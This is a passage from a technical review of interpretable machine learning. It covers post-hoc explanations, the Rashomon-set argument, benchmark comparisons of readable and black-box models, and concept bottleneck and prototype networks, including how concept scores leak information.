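This finding is a problem for advocates of interpretable models as well as advocates of post-hoc explanations, since the readable models in the experiments were perfectly faithful explanations of themselves. It undermines the assumption that showing people a model's workings will make them better at catching its errors, though it doesn't show that transparency is useless to an auditor who has weeks to study a model. Features that people can't understand are unlikely to make errors easier to catch.

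Professional training may not solve the problem either. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists understood common interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. In Krishna and colleagues' own study of conflicting explanations, practitioners who chose one picked the SHAP-based method in about two-thirds of its comparisons. They had no correct answer to check their choice against, so the method's popularity is not evidence of accuracy.

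### Finding faults and justifying decisions

The evidence best supports using explanations as clues. For example, integrated gradients suggested that the name "charles" led a network to predict a yes/no question. A developer could have tested this by putting other names into hundreds of questions and counting how many answers changed. If the clue had been false, the test would have wasted only an afternoon. Scientists can likewise treat an attribution as a hypothesis, provided they test it on new data or in a laboratory.

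An explanation that reveals no fault is much weaker evidence than one that does. Attributions can miss the effect of deleted words, and a developer can design a model to produce innocent explanations. Oh also cites a 2022 study by Adebayo and others, which found that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal a misleading correlation that the user doesn't already suspect. An explanation may therefore help a developer find a fault, but it can't show that there are none.

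The tests give little support to using an attribution to justify a single decision. An applicant refused a loan needs a reason that is correct in their case, which a good average benchmark score can't guarantee. The applicant usually can't rerun the system to check the reason, and the lender can choose among methods that disagree. Shanklin and colleagues cite legal research warning that this ambiguity lets companies pick explanations that are hard to contest.

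Rerunning the whole system without the sentence about the missed payment gives the applicant a more reliable reason. But the result applies only to that edit of that letter, and it doesn't show whether a missed payment should have counted so heavily.

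## When does an accurate interpretable model exist?

A lender would need no separate explanation if a readable model predicted defaults as well as its black box. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, though many developers expect complicated models to be more accurate. Her claim is mainly about data that are "structured, with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", which in practice means tables with columns such as age, debt or number of earlier arrests.

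### Evidence against a trade-off

The three-rule CORELS list for predicting arrests uses only age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. COMPAS also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. (With 130 independent answers, the figure is 73%.)

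This comparison doesn't show that a short list can match the best black box, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and nobody trained it for accuracy on these data. Other studies Rudin cites support her claim better, because in them standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model that people could read directly, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, had described a similar result in 2001. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, as Rudin recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect,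 and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

Rudin's third example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and cable records from the nineteenth century. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team gained more by showing readable models to power engineers, whose comments helped it correct the data and build better features. Interpretability therefore made this project's predictions more accurate. But the engineers could comment only because they recognised the features, and they would not have recognised embeddings of the dispatchers' notes.

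Rudin helped develop the readable models in all three of her examples, so independent comparisons are needed too. She also offers a general reason to expect similar results elsewhere.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Different models often predict almost equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The Rashomon set of a class of models F is

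{ f in F : error of f ≤ lowest error in F + θ },

where θ is the loss of accuracy one is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 31%.

Rudin argues that when data are finite, the set of accurate models is often large and varied. A large set probably includes some complicated models that simpler ones can closely approximate. These simpler models are nearly as accurate, so they belong to the set too.

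*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) made this argument precise. It defines the Rashomon ratio as the fraction of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose the ratio is 1% and a simpler class consists of 500 models picked at random from the larger one. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

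The paper acknowledges that simple models are not a random sample in practice, so another of its theorems instead assumes that every good complicated model has a simple model within a small distance δ of it, and that a small change to a model has only a small effect on its error. The number of good simple models is then at least the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit into the Rashomon set. A larger set has room for more balls, so it guarantees more good simple models.

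Measuring the Rashomon set directly is usually impractical, but comparing very different algorithms is an easy way to get a clue about its size. If several perform about equally well, the set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens so often with data about people. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job, that the data don't include. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and then chance flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. With more variance, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases. When analysts notice this, they switch to a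 simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class are good, which the researchers confirmed on 19 datasets.

Finding the simple models can still take a lot of computation, though less than it used to. The method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) computed a Rashomon set of decision trees for the COMPAS data in 0.14 seconds, compared with 357 seconds for an earlier method, TreeFARMS.

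### Simple models that nobody can understand

None of these results depends on what the features mean. If someone renamed the columns of the arrest data V1, V2 and V3 and rescaled the numbers, every model would have an exact counterpart that makes the same errors, so the Rashomon set would contain just as many short rule lists as before. But one of the rules might now be "if V1 is below 0.31 and V2 is 1, predict an arrest", which people couldn't understand without knowing what V1 and V2 mean.

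The public card-fraud data could likewise have thousands of accurate three-rule models, but their rules would all be about the same 28 unexplained components.

Opaque features also remove one benefit of having many good models. Rudin considers it an advantage that experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. A fraud investigator could choose between a rule about foreign shops and a rule about unusual amounts, but would have no reason to prefer a rule about the opaque feature V4 to one about V11.

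If nobody can translate the inputs back into familiar terms, developers have to compute new, readable features from them. The Rashomon argument then applies to models that use the new features. It can show that a simple model is probably as good as a complicated one using the same features, but it can't show how much information was lost when those features replaced the original input.

### Do the readable features carry enough information?

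Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal condition for losing nothing important. Let X be the full input, Y the outcome and C the readable features. The features are complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the full input X adds about the outcome Y once the readable features C are known. It equals the uncertainty about Y given C, minus the uncertainty about Y given both C and X.

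Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the feature "has scales". Suppose half the photographs show lizards and half show frogs, and the only readable features are "has four legs" and "lays eggs". Both features are true of every animal shown, so they leave one bit of uncertainty about whether an animal is a reptile. The photograph removes all of that uncertainty, so I(Y; X | C) is one bit. No model that uses only these two features can be right more than half the time, however complicated it is. Adding "has scales" reduces I(Y; X | C) to zero.

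Features can be complete even if the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose that among borrowers with a certain income and debt, 20% default, and their letters contain no further clue about which of them will default. Reading the letters doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so income and debt are complete for these borrowers.

Incomplete features and an unpredictable outcome are easy to confuse, since both can make every model on C perform equally badly. To check which is the case, developers can train a black box on the full input. If it clearly outperforms even a flexible model on C, the readable features probably omit predictive information. If it doesn't, the features may be complete, or the black box may have failed to learn what they omit.

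The total cost of using a readable model has two parts:

error of the simple rule on C − lowest possible error on X

= (lowest possible error on C − lowest possible error on X)

+ (error of the simple rule on C − lowest possible error on C).

The first part is the extra error from losing information, and the second is the extra error from keeping the rule simple. If we measure error by log loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the actual outcome, the first part is exactly I(Y; X | C). An interpretable model can therefore match the best black box only if the readable features keep the information that predicts the outcome and a simple rule can combine them.

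A simple model may be inaccurate even when the features are complete and readable. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its 20 switches are up. An additive model can't do better than guessing, because no single switch's position helps predict whether the lamp is on. A decision tree that tests one switch at a time needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million. The problem disappears if a developer adds the feature "an odd number of switches are up".

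The complexity of the rule is now in the new feature. This is harmless here because anyone can count switches. But a lender could also have a neural network compute a feature called "likely to default" and then refuse every applicant who has it. The feature might be complete and the rule would be very simple, but the feature would contain the entire black box. A readable feature therefore needs both a familiar name and a value that people can check without relying on the network.

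Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete features are normal because labelling examples is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts will matter. Even models that get their concepts without human labels tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes this to missing information, although an overly simple rule or mistakes in detecting the concepts could also contribute.

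### How much accuracy do readable models lose on tables?

When every model receives the same columns of a table, any accuracy a simple model loses comes from the simplicity of its rule, not from missing features. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark for such comparisons. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the benchmark's 51 datasets were chosen from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tables.

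*TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods as of October 2026. The best are tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance and then applied to new tables. The main readable competitor is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can include terms for pairs of features. The table shows single tuned models, except for the two foundation models, which ran with default settings.

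| Model | Type | Elo rating | Win rate against other methods | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 95% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 92% | 7.6% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,389 | 59% | 16.9% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,336 | 54% | 18.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,220 | 41% | 21.2% |
| Random forest | Average of many trees | 1,138 | 33% | 23.4% |
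| Linear model | Weighted sum | 949 | 17% | 34.6% |

The gaps are relative. A gap of 21% would mean, for example, an error of 10% when the best method's error is about 8%.

These results support part of Rudin's case. The EBM outperforms random forests, which are black boxes, and does far better than linear models. Rudin considers linear models too simple for a fair test of interpretability, because they can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off. The standings include no short decision trees or rule lists, so they don't test her claim that carefully optimised trees are accurate enough for most noisy problems.

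But the benchmark also shows a trade-off. CatBoost leads the EBM by 168 points, so on the standard Elo scale it should win on nearly three datasets out of four. Tuning improved each model by only about 30 points, although Rudin has argued that tuning often makes more difference than the choice of algorithm.

The lead of the best black boxes has also grown quickly. In *TabArena*'s mid-2025 standings, a neural network called RealMLP was 80 Elo points ahead of CatBoost when both were tuned and ensembled. By October 2026, Kumo-Tabular led the same version of CatBoost by 557 points. This comparison is rough because Elo ratings depend on which methods are included, but *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also puts foundation models far ahead of CatBoost. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. That may still be true of the noisiest ones, which the standings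 don't list separately, but it is no longer safe to assume for tabular data in general.

Rudin could reply that benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they don't measure improvements like those her team in New York made after reading its models. This is a good reason for a lender to try a readable model first, if it has staff who will study the model and correct the data.

Other comparisons find smaller differences. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though their advantage had narrowed over time. The review predates the foundation models at the top of the 2026 standings. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds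 that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, as it does with the 20 switches.

An additive model can recover some accuracy by including terms for pairs of features, but this makes it harder to read. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with a term for every pair on 300 datasets. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. But with 20 features, such a model has 20 curves and 190 two-dimensional surfaces, too many for anyone to take in at once.

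The same researchers trained the models with a region of each dataset removed, then tested them on that region. On 18 of 22 datasets, their additive model lost less accuracy on these unfamiliar cases than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method. Its R² (the share of variation a model explains) fell by 0.25 less on average, although two datasets account for most of this difference. If later applicants differ from earlier ones, a lender's black box may therefore lose some of the advantage it had in testing.

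### Images, text and sound

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for pixels and sound recordings, and that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision. Simple models on raw signals work only in special cases. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) shows a linear model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Displayed as a picture, its weights are negative on the left and right, where a zero has ink and a one doesn't. People can understand this model because the digits are in about the same place in every image, whereas a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph.

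The Rashomon argument is also weaker for recognising objects. Rudin points out that if a picture contains a chair, "chair" is always the right label, so there is no randomness in the outcome. Without randomness, there may be fewer good models and less reason to expect a simple one among them.

When a lender predicts defaults from applicants' letters, the input is raw text but the outcome is noisy. A borrower who writes a reassuring letter may still lose their job and default. This noise makes a simple rule more likely to be accurate enough. A linear classifier on embeddings is already a simple rule, but the lender lacks readable features, such as "mentions a missed payment", that keep the information in the letters that predicts default.

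People can create such features by reading the letters if there are only a few hundred, but this would be slow and expensive for a large lender. If a neural network reads them instead, it may miss a payment problem or report one that the letter doesn't mention, which can make the model less accurate. The lender can detect these mistakes by comparing the network's answers with those of people who read a sample of the letters.

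## How can a model decide through named concepts or known examples?

A lender that uses a neural network to read letters could build a concept bottleneck model, in which the network outputs only named properties, such as "mentions a missed payment", and a short formula computes the decision from them. The lender could also use a prototype network, which compares parts of the new letter with parts of known ones and adds up the similarities to make the decision. Researchers have developed both designs mainly for photographs, where the raw inputs are pixels.

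### A bottleneck of named concepts

Face and animal recognition systems were already using named concepts in 2009, but networks trained directly on the final task soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to the idea with modern networks. Their model has two parts:

prediction = f(g(x)).

The concept extractor g turns the input x into one score per concept, and the predictor f turns those scores into a prediction. Because f never receives x, it can use only the information in the concept scores. A developer can convert an ordinary network to this design by resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept.

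Training requires examples with both the right answer and the true concept values. A concept loss measures how far g's scores are from the true concepts, and a task loss measures how far f's predictions are from the right answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use these losses. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns separately from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, so it can adapt to g's typical mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

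task loss + λ × concept loss.

If λ is close to zero, the concepts have little effect on training and the model is an ordinary black box with a narrow middle layer. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

### Correcting a concept

The standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 of its yes/no concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes. The following example uses invented numbers and only two species, the yellow-billed and the black-billed cuckoo. Suppose the photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo with its bill in shadow.

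| Concept | Score from g | Weight for yellow-billed | Weight for black-billed | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow on the bill | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All-black bill | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reddish-brown wings | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red ring around the eye | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The yellow-billed cuckoo gets 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.0 points and the black-billed cuckoo gets 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5, so the model chooses the wrong species. A birdwatcher who looks at the concept scores can see that the two bill scores are wrong. After they correct both, the totals are 4.4 and 0.1, and the prediction changes to yellow-billed.

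This is called an intervention. It lets people help with a task they couldn't do alone, since many can recognise a yellow bill without knowing the species. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that people can use interventions to give the model information in advance, as when a radiologist reports a bone spur before the model processes the X-ray. But an intervention doesn't change the extractor, which may make the same mistake on the next shaded bill.

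Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true values. In a second task, their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird photographs, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. These results are optimistic because they assume the person correcting the model never makes a mistake.

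Correcting concepts helped most after independent training, because f had learned from true concept values, the same kind of input that corrections supply. When joint training gave the concepts too little weight, correcting them made the X-ray predictions slightly worse. In the sequential and joint bird models, f received unbounded scores instead of probabilities. No score obviously meant "yes", so the researchers substituted a high value from the training data. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error rate without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used unbounded scores.

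The accuracy of these early models depended on the task. On the X-rays, all three training methods did about as well as a standard network, and the sequential model needed only a quarter of the data to match it. On the birds, the standard network misidentified the species 17.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two methods.

The bottleneck can also reduce errors when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The standard network's error rate was 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' rates were between 48% and 50%. Many species share each concept, so "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less closely tied to any one of them than a species was.

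### Concepts without hand labelling

Few datasets come with concept labels for every example. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this requirement by adding the bottleneck to a network that somebody has already trained. For each concept, they collect about 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, possibly from another dataset. They fit a linear boundary between the two sets of embeddings and use the direction c perpendicular to it as the concept's direction. An image with embedding z then gets the concept score

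(z · c) / (c · c).

If the direction for "mentions a missed payment" were (1, 1), the letter with embedding (3, 1) would score 4 / 2 = 2 on that concept. A sparse linear model then predicts from the concept scores, while the original network stays frozen.

With only eight medical concepts, such a model distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963, where 0.5 is chance). On a second set of lesion images, it scored 0.736 against the original network's 0.821. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, its accuracy was 52.0% against 70.1%, probably because the 170 concepts were too coarse for the categories.

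Developers can also edit the final formula, for example by removing a concept that shouldn't affect a category. Unlike an intervention, this changes the model's behaviour on every later image. In a user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, such edits improved accuracy on new kinds of data without retraining.

Label-free models need no labelled examples of the concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each category. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a category's name, since a concept called "lemon" would not explain why an image shows a lemon. The image-and-text model CLIP then scored how well each phrase matched each training image, and these scores replaced human labels in training the extractor.

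On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the resulting model had 4,505 concepts and was right 71.95% of the time, compared with 76.13% for the original network. Part of this loss came from limiting each category to about 30 concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues imposed a similar limit on the original network's unnamed features, its accuracy fell to 74.35%.

A user can check 30 weights for one category but won't check thousands of concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the bottleneck one concept at a time. It starts with a large pool of unnamed features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the network's embeddings, and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with a black-box model. A few dozen features often come close to matching the black box, and only these need names. The model can also use fewer concepts on easy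 images and more on hard ones.

### Side channels

If the named concepts leave out something important, developers can add a side channel, which is another route for information to reach the prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the concept model, then fit a second linear model on the whole embedding to correct the concept model's errors. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original model's 70.1%.

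However, a side channel can make interventions fail. Suppose the cuckoo model has a side channel that also responds to the dark bill and gives the black-billed cuckoo 5 extra points. After the birdwatcher's correction, the totals are 4.4 for yellow-billed and 5.1 for black-billed, so the prediction is still wrong. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that people can't cleanly change one concept when a side channel may carry information about it.

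Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their side channel mostly changed wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged. Users can switch it off to see what the concepts alone would predict. On CIFAR-100, however, this would lower accuracy by 16 percentage points, so the concepts explain much less of the model's performance than its final accuracy suggests.

### Passing only text to the classifier

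*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. Qwen3-VL, a model that can process images, writes several captions for each photograph, following instructions to describe features such as colour, shape and markings. A filter replaces the names of categories and broader groups with phrases like "the object". A separate text classifier then predicts the category from each caption, and the system averages the results. The classifier never receives the image, so no information from the image can bypass the captions.

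The system identified 76.9% of the birds in CUB and 73.9% of the images in ImageNet. The paper does not compare the system with a black box, but it cites another recent bottleneck model that scored 86.7% and 81.6%. The system was particularly weak on flowers, scoring 84.2% against 97.9% for one of the older designs, perhaps because captions omit fine visual details.

People can intervene by editing a caption. On the 20 bird species that the system most often got wrong, adding one phrase to the caption raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. But the researchers chose a phrase typical of the correct species, which gave the system a hint about the answer. The test shows that the classifier responds to the text, but it doesn't show that users could find and correct its mistakes.

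The classifier, RoBERTa, is also a neural network, so a reader can understand every word of the caption and still need a post-hoc explanation of the decision. Cagliyan and colleagues delete phrases and measure the effect on the output to find out which ones mattered.

### How much accuracy do bottlenecks lose now?

Results from different papers are hard to compare because better image encoders raise the accuracy of every design. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 ImageNet categories. With an older encoder, its bottleneck model scored 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe, a linear classifier on the same embeddings. With the strongest encoder tested, the scores were 96.1% and 96.6%. The gap with the older encoder was wider on photographs of 365 kinds of places, where the bottleneck model scored 35.4% and the linear probe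 47.3%.

They also identified a reason to distrust small gaps. In many post-hoc and label-free models, both the extractor and the predictor are linear, so together they form a single linear classifier on the embedding. With enough concepts, such a model can be as accurate as a linear probe, whatever the concepts are called. One scored over 85% with random strings of letters as its concepts. Tapli and colleagues therefore put a nonlinear step inside the extractor, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts.

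The most recent broad comparison, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses the same CLIP encoder for every method. The table shows the percentage of images each method classified correctly.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Monuments | Flowers | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no concepts | 84.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 | 93.1 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 79.7 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
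| Joint bottleneck | 57.1 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 82.5 | 82.0 | 98.9 | 92.2 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 76.1 | 72.6 | 97.9 | 91.7 |
| EA-CBM | 86.0 | 92.1 | 99.3 | 92.5 |

None of these bottlenecks loses more than 1.4 points on dishes, but the label-free version loses more than 15 on monuments. Joint training was the most accurate of the three methods on birds in 2020 but is by far the worst on birds here, so neither result supports a general ranking of the training methods.

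Yan and colleagues propose EA-CBM, which scores each concept at every location in the image and averages the results. Its training uses outlines or markers that show where the concept appears. EA-CBM outperforms the linear probe on birds and monuments, but it had the advantage of training that adjusted the last block of the encoder, whereas a linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged. With that block frozen, EA-CBM's accuracy fell to 75.5% on birds and 87.2% on monuments, below the probe on both. A fairer test would compare it with a black box whose encoder had also been adjusted.

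Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each bird photograph. The best classifier identified only about 37% of the species. The annotations contain mistakes, but a bottleneck model that scores 86% is probably using information beyond what its concept names describe.

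### Deciding by similarity to known examples

A prototype network needs no concept names. Rudin and her colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in 2019 under the slogan "this looks like that". It divides a photograph into a grid of patches and computes an embedding for each. It also stores a set of prototypes for each bird species. Each prototype is the embedding of a patch from a real training photograph, so users can look at the original patch, such as the bill of a particular cuckoo.

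For each prototype, the network finds the patch of the new photograph with the closest embedding. If d is the distance between the two, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large when the embeddings nearly coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

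Suppose each cuckoo species has two prototypes, a bill and a tail, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. The squared distances to the yellow-billed prototypes are 0.1 for the bill and 1 for the tail, which give similarities of 2.40 and 0.69 and a total of 3.09. For the black-billed prototypes, the squared distances are 0.5 and 3, so the similarities are 1.10 and 0.29 and the total is 1.39. The network classifies the bird as a yellow-billed cuckoo, mainly because its bill is close to the yellow-billed prototype.

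During training, the network learns embeddings that place patches near prototypes of their own species and far from prototypes of other species. Developers periodically replace each prototype with the nearest real patch from its species, so that it always corresponds to a picture.

These examples determine the score, unlike similar cases retrieved after a decision, because their similarities to the input are part of the calculation. The same design can work for text, as in the stand-in that Wei and colleagues built for language models.

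The comparison by Yan and colleagues includes two models that combine prototypes with named concepts. ProtoCBM, which predicts concepts from similarities to prototypes, scored 85.6% on birds and beat the linear probe on seven of eight datasets. PGCM, which matches segmented image parts to prototypes, scored only 66.0% on birds and beat the probe on two of the six datasets where it could run. An accurate model can therefore include prototypes, but these results don't measure the accuracy of a network that uses prototypes alone.

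The examples also don't show why two patches match. Their embeddings may be similar because of colour, texture or lighting. A patch's location can also mislead, because its embedding may contain information from elsewhere in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a deep network's internal grid need not line up with the image.

### Which parts can people read?

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual bottleneck model as a complex network that produces the concepts, followed by a simple predictor that is often linear and sparse. The other designs put the boundary between readable and opaque parts in different places.

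| Design | What people can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Concept scores and their weights | The concept extractor |
| Label-free bottleneck | Concept scores and their weights | The extractor, and the CLIP model that supplied its training scores |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | The concepts' share of the result | The extractor and the side channel |
| Caption bottleneck | The captions | The captioning model and the text classifier |
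| Prototype network | The matched examples, their similarities and weights | The network whose embeddings determine what counts as similar |

People can check some of the readable parts without understanding the opaque ones. If a bottleneck model scores an applicant's letter as mentioning a missed payment, a loan officer can reread the letter and correct the score. If a prototype network gives the letter a similarity of 2.40 to one from someone who defaulted, the officer can read both letters and disagree with the comparison, but can't determine from them what the number should have been.

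## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A loan officer who sees "mentions a missed payment: 0.8" will assume that the score measures missed payments. But the formula that turns such scores into a decision can be just as accurate if the score measures something else. The score may contain information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage, or it may measure the concept poorly.

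### How a concept score leaks

Suppose that no letter in a batch mentions a missed payment, and that half of the writers later default. The true value of the concept is "no" for every letter, so it can't help predict defaults. But the extractor gives 0.3 to letters from people who will default and 0.1 to the rest, perhaps because anxious letters look a little like letters about missed payments. Every score is below 0.5, so the extractor labels every letter correctly. Yet a predictor that refuses everyone who scores above 0.2 will refuse exactly the people who default.

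An officer who rereads a refused letter will find no missed payment in it and may correctly change the 0.3 to 0. That would erase the information behind the refusal, and the system would then approve someone who will default.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced a measure of this effect, which later work calls concept-to-label leakage. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the outcome, then

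leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much of that uncertainty the score or the true concept removes. In the example, H(y) is one bit, the score removes all of it and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1. If the true concept had removed 0.4 bits, the leakage would be 0.6. Rounding every score to yes or no would reduce the leakage to zero.

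The same subtraction works for pairs of concepts. The score for "mentions a missed payment" might predict whether the writer lost a job better than real mentions of missed payments do. Parisini and colleagues describe a medical case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. Training may hide that information in the score for tumour grade, so a clinician who corrects the grade also changes the model's information about the spread.

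The measure can miss leakage because it is computed for one concept at a time. Two scores that reveal the outcome only in combination would both get a leakage of zero.

### Why the bottleneck doesn't hold

The first clear evidence came a year after Koh and colleagues revived the design. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade jointly had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), so the single score must have contained much more than the concept. When the extractor learned the concept separately, the error was about the same as with the true value, so separate training seemed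 to solve the problem.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe. They trained an extractor on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Knowing that a digit is neither a 4 nor a 5 doesn't help with this, so the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score between 0 and 1 depends on how far an image is from the boundary of the concept, and this distance depends partly on the image's overall shape, even when the answer is always "no".

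They also tried meaningless concepts, each defined by which side of a random boundary an image fell on. With 100 of these, the scores were enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 92.4% accuracy. When the scores were rounded to yes or no, accuracy was still 78.3%. Rounding therefore removes the extra information within each score, but a long list of yes/no answers can describe an image well even if no single answer means anything.

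In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute this to the training objective, which rewards each score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They withheld some attributes of each image from training, then measured how much the model's internal values revealed about those attributes beyond what the concepts implied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an ordinary network's values removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes, and a bottleneck model's removed 18.5%. On bird photographs, both removed 3.8%.

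Their remedy penalizes whatever the true concept can't predict. For a yes/no concept, it pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so that all images with the concept get similar scores. On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, the strongest penalty reduced the leaked information from 28.1% to zero. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, so most of the original model's success had come from information outside its concepts. On CIFAR-10, the same setting reduced the leaked information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

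The remedy may also be hard to reproduce. Almudévar and colleagues report that it recognised about 96% of the concepts in bird photographs, but it recognised only 72% when Alshami and colleagues tested it for their benchmark, CBM-Bench. The other models in that benchmark scored at least 95%.

Better detection of the concepts seems to reduce leakage too. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) found that the concepts their model detected poorly leaked the most when it sorted illustrated news articles. They then added the leakage formula to the training objective and report that this drastically reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy. But their "true" concept values came from software that compared each article with the concept's name. A low leakage score therefore shows only that the model adds little information to the software's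 labels, which may be wrong.

### Why random concepts work

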